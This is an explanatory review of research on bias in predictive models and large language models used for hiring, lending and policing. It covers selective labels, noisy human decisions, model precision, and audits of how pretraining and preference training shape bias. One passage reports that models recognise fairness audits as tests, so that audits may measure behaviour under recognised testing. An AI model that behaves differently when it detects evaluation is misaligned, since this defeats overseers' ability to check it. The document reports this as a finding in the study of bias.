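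*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a test on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In the dataset, Black people were classed as high risk 2.07 times as often as white people. A logistic regression trained on it classed Black people as high risk 2.66 times as often as white people. The paper infers that COMPAS must amplify bias at least as much, because simple models like this one predict better than COMPAS. That inference is weak, since a less accurate model does not necessarily amplify bias more.

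### How prejudice can lower predicted risk

In all these cases the training data contain a label for everyone. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, studied selective labels produced by a prejudiced decision-maker. In their main example, police officers stop pedestrians and search some of them for contraband. The data show what each search found, but not what the unsearched pedestrians were carrying.

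Two more assumptions matter. Officers can see things that the data lack, such as how a person behaves. They are also prejudiced, in the sense that they search African Americans on weaker suspicion than white people. Let *Y* be 1 if a pedestrian carries contraband, *X* the recorded facts, *U* what only the officer sees, and *R* 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people. An officer gains 1 from finding contraband, pays a cost *c* for each search, and gets an extra benefit *τ* from searching an African American. The officer therefore searches when

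$$E[Y \mid X,U,R] \ge c - \tau R$$

The left side is the officer's estimate of the chance of finding something. A higher *τ* means more prejudice, which lowers the threshold for searching African Americans.

A data scientist then trains a model on the searched pedestrians to predict *Y* from *X* and *R*. By Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 1, more prejudice either lowers the model's predicted risk for African Americans or leaves it unchanged. It doesn't affect the predicted risk for white pedestrians.

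An invented example shows why. Suppose 300 African American pedestrians have identical recorded facts, but 100 look calm to the officers, 100 look nervous and 100 look highly suspicious. Five of the calm group, 20 of the nervous group and 50 of the suspicious group carry contraband, so the true rate is 25%. The cost *c* is 0.4.

Officers without prejudice search only the suspicious group and find contraband on half of them. The model's data doesn't record who looked suspicious, so it learns that people with these recorded facts carry contraband 50% of the time, twice the true rate. If *τ* is 0.25, the bar drops to 0.15. Officers then search the nervous group too and find contraband on 70 of the 200 people searched, so the model learns a rate of 35%. If *τ* is 0.4, they search everybody and the model learns the true rate, 25%. If white pedestrians behave the same way, the model still estimates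 a rate of 50% for them, because officers search only the most suspicious of them.

The proof follows the same steps. Write *μ* for the true average risk among people with the same recorded facts and race, and *U\** for how far the officer's estimate for one person differs from that average. Officers search when *U\** is at least *T* = *c* − *τR* − *μ*, so the model's prediction is

$$E[Y \mid X,R,\text{searched}] = \mu + E[U^* \mid U^* \ge T]$$

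More prejudice lowers *T*, which adds people whose *U\** is lower than that of everyone already in the sample, so the average falls. If officers knew nothing beyond the recorded facts, *U\** would be zero for everyone and the officers' prejudice would not affect the prediction.

Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". They argue that if a model trained on prejudiced officers' searches is unfair to African Americans, one trained on unprejudiced officers' searches would be even more unfair to them. They don't claim that the first model is fair.

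### Two labels that restore the prejudice

The result depends on both the label and the sample. Theorem 2 covers a model that predicts whether officers search a person, trained on everyone they stopped. Theorem 3 covers a model that predicts whether officers searched a person and found something, so everyone they didn't search counts as carrying nothing. In both cases, more prejudice raises the scores of African Americans or leaves them unchanged. The table shows what each model would learn about the 300 pedestrians.

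| Prejudice (*τ*) | People searched | Contraband, searched people only | Search, everyone | Search and contraband, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

White pedestrians who behave the same way always get the scores in the top row. If the model is trained on the most prejudiced officers' data with the label in the last column, it gives African Americans a score of 0.25 and white people 0.17, although both groups carry contraband equally often.

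In Theorem 1, every label is correct and prejudice only affects whose labels are in the data, whereas in Theorems 2 and 3 the data include everyone and prejudice affects the labels themselves. Labels like those in Theorems 2 and 3 are common. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring algorithms often predict the human decision, and that some medical applications record a missing outcome as zero.

The reversal can also happen in hiring, where prejudice leads to fewer labels for the disfavoured group instead of more. A prejudiced manager sets a higher bar for group B, so the few B applicants who are hired tend to be stronger than their files suggest. A model trained on employees' performance then gives a higher score to any B applicant with a similar file. As the manager's prejudice grows, the model's predictions for group B become less accurate, but the errors favour group B. If the manager instead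 lowered the bar for a group, a model trained on its members' performance would underrate later applicants from that group.

The original hiring example can't show this effect, because its files reveal who is qualified and its managers never hired anyone unqualified. A model trained on honest performance ratings would learn no prejudice against group B, but it would still have no examples of failure to learn from.

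### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their theorems on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police could stop and search people on the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They include the officer's stated reason for each stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". Rambachan and Roth hid these reasons from the final models, so the reasons served as *U*.

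They kept only the stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, and split them at random into two parts. They fitted a logistic regression on one part to predict contraband from all the information, including the officer's reason. They then used it to score the people in the other part, and treated those with low scores as if officers had never searched them. They controlled the amount of prejudice by setting a different cutoff for each race. Half of the people always counted as searched, while the African American share of those searched ranged from 80% to 95%.

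They then trained models on each of the three labels and measured what share of African Americans each model placed in the top half of predicted risk. As prejudice increased, this share fell for the model that predicted contraband among searched people and rose for the other two.

This shows that the effect persists in realistic data with a limited sample. It doesn't show that real officers behave as the theory assumes, because Rambachan and Roth added the prejudice themselves, in exactly the form their theorems require. They also started with people whom officers had actually searched, so the data already reflected any selection by those officers.

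The theory also assumes that officers record contraband honestly, without planting evidence or ignoring it, and that prejudice works like an extra reward for searching one group. Rambachan and Roth warn that the results might differ if the bias came from stereotypes or from less reliable judgements about one group. Correcting for the selection is also difficult. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies how to compare algorithms with human decisions when the human may have known things that aren't in the data. For the loss functions it considers, the data narrow the answer to a range, and a single answer requires further assumptions about the people missing from the data.

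### Inconsistent decisions as accidental experiments

Rambachan and Roth's theorems still hold when the officers make random errors of judgement, provided that the errors meet certain conditions. Cowgill (2019) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that prejudice can be corrected only if there are such errors.

In Cowgill's model, a screener chooses which applicants to test for a job. Applicants are of two equally common types. Type 1 applicants pass the test with probability *p₁* and Type 0 applicants with a lower probability *p₀*, but the screener is prejudiced in favour of Type 0. Sometimes an accident, such as the weather or the screener's mood, outweighs the prejudice, so the screener picks Type 1 with some probability *q*, which is at most a half. These accidents are unrelated to the applicants' ability, so they work like a small, unplanned experiment in testing Type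 1 applicants.

An engineer then trains a model to predict whether an applicant was tested and passed, with everyone untested counted as zero. The model gives Type 1 a score of *qp₁* and Type 0 a score of (1 − *q*)*p₀*, and the company always picks the type with the higher score. This is Type 1 if

$$q > \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}$$

Suppose Type 1 applicants pass 80% of the time and Type 0 applicants 40%. The threshold for *q* is then one third.

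| Share of picks that are Type 1 | Score, Type 1 | Score, Type 0 | Model always picks | Pass rate of human's picks | Pass rate of model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 | Type 0 | 48% | 40% |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.24 | Type 1 | 56% | 80% |

In the top row, the model does worse than the prejudiced human because it reproduces the prejudice without the lucky exceptions. In the bottom row, there were enough exceptions to show that Type 1 applicants are better, but the model still underestimates them, scoring them as a third better when they are twice as good. Cowgill proves that this underestimate disappears only if the screener picks at random. The amount of inconsistency needed to correct a prejudice is lower when the difference in quality is larger.

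Cowgill uses the same label as Theorem 3, and the two results are compatible. More prejudice lowers *q* and therefore Type 1's score, but Type 1 can still score higher only if its real advantage is large enough. In the hiring example, groups A and B are equally qualified, so the threshold is one half, and a prejudiced screener's *q* never exceeds it.

The threshold exists only because the engineer counts untested people as failures. In Cowgill's model, chance alone decides who gets tested within each type, so each type's pass rate among the people tested is its true pass rate. Given enough records, an engineer who trained only on those people could rank the types correctly with any amount of inconsistency above zero.

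Cowgill also considers prejudice in the test results themselves. In the example above, if the examiners discount Type 1's successes by half or more, no amount of inconsistency in the screening helps. This matters for a company that replaces the label "hired" with a manager's performance rating, because the manager may be prejudiced too.

As evidence, Cowgill cites three studies that directly compared human and algorithmic decisions, including one on bail and one on résumé screening, and reports that the algorithms reduced bias in all three. These results fit the theory but don't show that inconsistency was the reason for the reduction. If the theory is right, an engineer who looks for a close fit will tend to choose data in which prejudice is hardest to correct, because models fit old decisions best when those decisions were consistent.

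### When more precise predictions increase discrimination

The company in Cowgill's paper lets the model decide, but in many settings a person still decides and the model only gives advice. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, argue that fairness research should therefore examine how predictions change human decisions.

*Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023), a working paper from Queen's University in Canada, describes how advice from an unbiased model can make discrimination worse. The model predicts each loan applicant's risk of default correctly on average, but with random errors. A loan officer adds a penalty to the predicted risk of every minority applicant and refuses anyone whose risk is then above a cutoff. True risk has the same distribution among minority applicants as among others.

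If the cutoff is 0.50 and the penalty is 0.10, white applicants need a predicted risk of 0.50 or less, and minority applicants 0.40 or less. Under the officer's rule, a minority applicant with a true risk of 0.45 should be refused, although a white applicant with the same risk would get the loan. But if the model happens to predict a risk below 0.40, the minority applicant gets the loan and is, in Khan's phrase, "saved by randomness". The bank now buys a better model, which cuts the typical error from 0.10 to 0.01. The table gives the resulting approval rates.

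| True risk | Old model: white | Old model: minority | New model: white | New model: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 93% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 69% | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 31% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

For applicants with a true risk of 0.45, the gap grows from 38 percentage points to 100. For the other two rows, it shrinks from 24 points to zero. Khan proves that greater precision never reduces discrimination against minority applicants whose true risk lies between the two cutoffs. Total discrimination can rise or fall, depending on how many applicants are in that range. In Khan's calculations, it tends to rise when most applicants' risks are close to the cutoff, and it can fall when they are far from it.

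The paper is a preliminary draft that uses only simulated data, and it assumes that the officer keeps adding the same penalty after the new model arrives. Khan defends this assumption for the short run because officers rarely know how a model works or hear how their decisions turned out. In a later policy paper, summarised in the John Deutsch Institute's *On Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), Khan adds that when a disparity grows after an organisation adopts a model, the growth alone doesn't show whether the cause is the training data, a changed cutoff or the people who override the model.

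Cowgill and Khan seem to disagree about whether noise is good or bad for the victims of prejudice because they make different assumptions about where the noise is and who decides. Cowgill's noise is in the past human decisions, where it produces evidence about people the screener would usually reject. The model learns from that evidence and then replaces the screener. Khan's noise is in the predictions, where it produces no new evidence and only lets some people get past a prejudiced officer, who still makes the decisions. Cowgill also assumes that the disfavoured applicants are better than the others, while Khan assumes they are equally good. Cowgill and Khan agree about what happens when an organisation removes the noise but keeps the prejudice. The top row of Cowgill's table shows this case, in which the machine-learning model does worse than the inconsistent human it replaced.

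A company that lets a model decide alone also changes the data for the next model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who scores people, observes outcomes only for those above the cutoff, and trains again on the results. Rambachan and Roth's reversal requires managers who act on information outside the files, and Cowgill's correction requires managers who make accidental exceptions. When the model decides alone, selection depends only on the recorded inputs, so neither condition holds. The company could make exceptions on purpose, as the algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* does by favouring applicants whose potential is uncertain. Without such exceptions, a company that applied the 0.5 cutoff to the original hiring example would hire nobody from group B, and its next model would have no performance ratings from that group to learn from.

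## How do language models take in social bias, and how does later training change it?

A company can also screen applicants without training a model on its own files. It can paste a job advert and an application into a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask whether to interview the person. The model's training data had no column headed "hired", but the model can still favour one group because ordinary text contains labels of another kind.

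### Every next word is a label

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The recorded label at each point is the word that the author actually wrote, and the loss is log loss, averaged over all *N* words:

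$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The best prediction is again an average, here how often each word follows that context in the training text. A name, a pronoun or a dialect is part of the context, so using it lowers the loss if it helps predict the words that follow.

Suppose the prejudiced managers wrote to each of the 1,000 qualified applicants, and the letters ended up in the training text. Each letter mentions the applicant's qualifications and first name, which reveals their group, and then continues "We are pleased" or "We are sorry". The best predictions are then the same as for the hiring record, although nobody built a dataset of hiring decisions. A model that uses the names gives "pleased" a probability of 0.90 for group A and 0.40 for group B, and has a lower loss than one that ignores them.

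If the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, it writes "pleased" to 40% of qualified B applicants. If the user sets the "temperature" to zero, the model always chooses the most probable word and writes "sorry" to all of them. Many audits use this setting, which works like the 0.5 cutoff in the earlier example.

Pretrained models do seem to learn stereotypes this way. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from 2025, most of the increase in this preference came in the first 7% of pretraining,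 while the model was also learning basic language skills.

They then compared these preferences with word counts from the training text, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero when two words appear together only as often as chance would predict, and its average over all pairs is the mutual information from the hiring calculation. The model tended to favor a stereotype more strongly when the text gave it more support. This correlation was absent before training and statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards. It is what we would expect from training on log loss, though it doesn't prove that the word counts caused the preferences.

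Removing a suspect source from the training text doesn't reliably reduce bias. Without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to neutral on both tests that Yahia and colleagues used, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

An association can also affect predictions about someone it has nothing to do with. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models a sentence that mentioned a stereotypically female concept the person in the sentence did not engage with, then asked for that person's likely gender. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%.

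### Preferences as a second set of labels

A pretrained model continues text but is not yet good at following instructions, so developers train it further, which researchers call post-training or alignment. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the words of good example answers. In preference training, people then compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Some developers have another model compare the answers using written principles.

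A standard method gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

This is logistic regression again, with "preferred" as the recorded label. Raters' careless clicks average out, but their consistent preferences remain, whatever the reasons for them. A written principle has a similar effect if the model applying it is consistent.

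Developers then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the letters example, the best compromise between the two satisfies

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{pleased})}{p_{\text{new}}(\text{sorry})} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(\text{pleased})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{sorry})}\times e^{(r_{\text{pleased}}-r_{\text{sorry}})/\beta}$$

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Preference training therefore multiplies the old odds instead of replacing them. The pretrained model's odds of "pleased" are 9 to 1 for qualified A applicants and 2 to 3 for qualified B applicants, which makes A's odds 13.5 times as high.

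| Effect of preference training | "Pleased", group A | "Pleased", group B | A's odds divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% | 13.5 |
| Triples the odds for everyone | 96% | 67% | 13.5 |
| Multiplies B's odds by 13.5 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Multiplies B's odds by 27 | 90% | 95% | 0.5 |

In the second row, the raters prefer good news regardless of group. At temperature zero, the model now writes "pleased" for everyone and would pass a simple test, but the association is as strong as before and could show up again under a harsher prompt. Removing the association requires a push that differs by group and is the right size. A larger push would reverse the gap, and the same push on a model with no gap would create one. Developers can't tell which row describes their model without measuring.

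### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They adapted a method economists use on human employers, which is to send matched applications that differ only in the name.

They started with 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. After dropping incomplete records, they had 24,024 pairs from 6,006adverts. They gave each model one applicant at a time, with the temperature at zero, and prompted it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test used 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

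Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510, divided by the total of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants. In the table, positive numbers favour white or male applicants, and an asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

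| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
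| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

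Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favour Black applicants, and the other four show no clear gap. The race gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap of 2.12 points is larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found within large American employers. Comparing the gaps in points understates the employers' bias relative to the model's, because GPT-3.5-turbo said "yes" to 91% of applicants, which makes 2.12 points a small relative difference. In a 2004 experiment with human employers, the gap was about 3.2 points, but callbacks were so rare that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more of them.

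All of these models learned to predict text, but the finished products differ even in which group they favour, so training on text that contains prejudice doesn't settle the direction of a product's bias. Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white applicants in their pretraining text, that developers' later training overcorrected, and that better methods are now bringing models back to neutral.

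Their audit can't test this explanation. It includes only one model from 2023 and no pretrained models, and developers change the training text, the model's size and the later training all at once. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B came from the same company four months apart, yet their race gaps differ by 2.85 points, more than the 2.73 points between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's models show a return to neutral, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the third-largest race gap.

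*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) also provides evidence against a simple reversal after 2023. It tested models mostly from 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that on average they were already 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés.

### The same models before and after

A better way to isolate the effect of later training is to compare a finished model with its own pretrained version. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this for ten pairs in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, which tested 29 models in all. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants, across 177 occupations. The résumés explicitly stated gender, race and disability.

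The 20 finished models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled applicants 6% less often than others. In the matched pairs, later training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

The pretrained models already leaned slightly in the same directions, so later training enlarged small preferences rather than reversing a bias in favour of white men. The pretrained models also barely did the task, since applicants' qualifications explained almost none of their choices. Later training raised the weight on qualifications by 235–352%, so part of the growth in the group effects may come from the models learning to use all the information they were given. The advantages for women and Black applicants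 grew somewhat more than the weight on qualifications, and the disability penalty grew less.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the difference in OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Among 110,295 safety examples, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argue for a group's equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea of a second set of labels that has a stronger effect for some groups than for others, but three groups in one dataset are weak evidence.

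Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 through four stages of training. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating a gender, and recorded which gender the model chose. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference training, and 3.14 times as high after a last stage that rewards checkable answers. The differences between occupations persisted. In the second row of the letters table, an overall shift likewise leaves the original association in place.

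The first jump is uncertain because the pretrained model needed a differently worded prompt. The later increases don't have this problem, but their cause is unclear. The fine-tuning data contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associate the 15 occupations with men, so simple word counts can't explain why the finished model writes about so many women.

### Why audits disagree

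Some results disagree because the models were asked different questions. In the study by Gerszberg and colleagues, the models that preferred to hire women also rated them as more qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them lower pay. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. A model learns to predict a hiring decision such as "Yes" and a salary such as "$85,000" from different text, and nothing in training forces the two predictions to be consistent.

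Other disagreements come from the signals that reveal an applicant's group. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a November audit, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models for salary estimates. Every model gave male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more a year for male versions, although it favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' audit.

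But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", where the female ones had words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the effect of these words from that of the name, title and pronouns. When they kept the wording the same, a male name, title and pronouns no longer had a significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimate. These male markers still raised the estimates of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral by 1.2% to 1.5% when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. For GPT-4o-mini, much of the apparent conflict between the two audits may therefore come from the adjectives.

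The wording and format of a request also affect how much bias a test finds. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked models to write an email telling an applicant the result. The emails often favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, but the ranking of groups changed with the wording of the request. *Beyond the Name* (2026) forced nine open models to choose between paired résumés. One group appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as another, but this gap came from the answer format and the order of the résumés.

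The audit with the newest models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found the least evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and each asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. They fixed their main test in advance and planned 36 comparisons between groups, none of which was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap in interview decisions was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group effect they measured on rankings.

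They also found that models recognise obvious tests. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models always ranked them equal. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. An audit that places identical résumés side by side may therefore measure how a model behaves when it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by also varying the applicants' quality, but they had only 12 basic profiles for each field, and names are a weaker signal than the explicit statements in Wang and colleagues' résumés.

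Models differ even on the same test, so an employer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb had language models score identical résumés under 400 names associated with five racial and ethnic groups. They found no significant differences between name groups for MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B, but 29 for Nemotron-3-Ultra. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score out of 100 was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

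### Associations that explicit tests miss

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people state openly, from implicit bias, which shows up in quick associations between words. The position paper *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that later training teaches models to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that models given later training appeared unbiased when asked directly but showed more stereotypes in word-association tasks than models without that training. In ambiguous contexts, their early layers represented race less strongly, which probably kept the safety training from taking effect. Strengthening this representation reduced the stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues found that largely the same internal parts of models contributed to stereotyped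 preferences before and after later training.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured an association inside three small models from 2024. They averaged each model's internal activity on statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and subtracted the average for novices. The difference is a direction that represents expertise. Pushing Llama-3-8B away from expertise along this direction cut the share of applicants it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the direction can affect decisions.

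They then had users mention their race, gender or income while asking a work question. These details changed the expertise score, even when the difficulty of the model's answer stayed the same. The differences didn't always follow familiar prejudices. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or low-income.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker support than its title suggests for its claim that seven recent models resist stereotypes on explicit tests but reproduce them on implicit ones. When asked directly which group should get authority or resources, the models chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time, compared with 82% when completing sentences. The paper's evidence on refusals is more convincing. The models refused 13.6% of requests to link a race to a negative description but only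 3.4% of those involving a positive one, so a user could still get the stereotype by asking who is "refined".

Hidden associations can bias a model against a group or in its favour. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. They also cite a 2025 study in which adding realistic detail to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants, despite instructions to avoid bias.

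None of these experiments trained a language model on a prejudiced employer's own decisions, which a company with 2,000 old files might want to do. In theory, if the model learns to write "hired" or "not hired" after each application, its loss on that answer is the log loss from the original example, so the best predictions for qualified applicants are again 0.90 and 0.40. The developer's earlier training only changes where the model starts. A short round of training might end before the model reaches those rates, but training until the model matched the company's records would teach it the managers' prejudice.

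## Would more data solve the problem?

If a company's model learned the managers' prejudice from 2,000 files, adding more files from the same managers would not fix this. The extra files would reduce the effect of chance but leave the effect of prejudice unchanged.

The careless managers treat both groups alike, so their hiring rates for the two groups differ only by chance, typically by √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / *n*), where *n* is the number of qualified applicants per group.

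| Qualified applicants per group | Typical gap, careless managers | Average gap, prejudiced managers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5 points | 50 points |
| 500 | 3.0 points | 50 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 50 points |
| 50,000 | 0.3 points | 50 points |

A model trained on a few dozen files could learn a gap between the groups' hiring rates that is due only to chance. With 50,000 files per group, that risk almost disappears, but the model then reproduces the prejudiced managers' hiring rates to within a fraction of a percentage point.

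### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random set of files. Variance is the error that arises because these models differ from one another. Bias, in a statistical sense unrelated to prejudice, is the error of their typical prediction compared with the best prediction the inputs allow. Noise, as before, is what even the best prediction gets wrong. If *N*, *B* and *V* stand for noise, bias and variance, the gap between two groups is

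$$\Gamma = \left|(N_A - N_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (V_A - V_B)\right|$$

Suppose the prejudiced managers' files cover 500 qualified applicants from group A but only 25 from group B, and the model predicts each group's observed hiring rate. Under squared loss, the noise for a group is *r*(1 − *r*) and the variance is *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *r* is the managers' underlying hiring rate for that group and *n* is the number of its applicants in the files.

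| Qualified applicants | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 500 files | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0902 |
| Group B, 25 files | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.2496 |
| Group B, 500 files | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.2405 |

Collecting 475 more files from group B removes nearly all of that group's variance but only narrows the gap between the groups from 0.159 to 0.150.

More examples reduce error from variance, more informative inputs reduce error from noise, and a more flexible model can reduce error from bias. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, equalising the groups' average errors requires either new inputs or predictions that are worse than the best available.

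They also describe how a group's error falls as its number of training examples grows:

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

More examples shrink only the first term. The constant *δ* contains the noise and whatever bias remains with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of 32,561 people from the US census, by training models to predict who earned more than $50,000. The models missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%. From curves fitted to these results, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. They also estimated that a gap of about 8 points between men and women would remain in how often the models wrongly predicted a high income.

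Better inputs might reduce the disparity that remains after adding more data. Among executives and managers, the model failed to identify 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, perhaps because the inputs explained men's salaries better than women's. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

All this assumes that the recorded labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues say historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work. Suppose the managers had hired every qualified A applicant and no B applicants. A model that used group membership could copy those decisions perfectly, so noise, bias, variance and the gap in error rates between the groups would all be zero.

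Better inputs can make matters worse when the labels are prejudiced. If the 200 qualified B applicants who got jobs had mostly attended the managers' old schools, adding a column for school would reduce the noise, but the model would then reproduce the managers' favouritism as well as their prejudice.

### Removing people and flipping labels

Ceccon and colleagues directly compared the effects of a shortage of data and label bias. They used five tabular datasets, covering income, reoffending, local crime rates, employment and credit, and two medical image datasets. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tabular data, and neural networks on the images. They withheld the protected attribute from the models and optimized them only for accuracy.

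In one set of experiments, Ceccon and colleagues deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They made the same changes to the validation data, which developers use to choose settings, but not to the test data. They ran each experiment ten times.

The table gives the average equal-opportunity gap, which is the share of positive cases the model classifies correctly in the advantaged group minus the same share in the disadvantaged group. The results for tabular data are from logistic regression. Proxy strength measures how well a separate model predicts a person's group from the other inputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

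| Dataset and attribute | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
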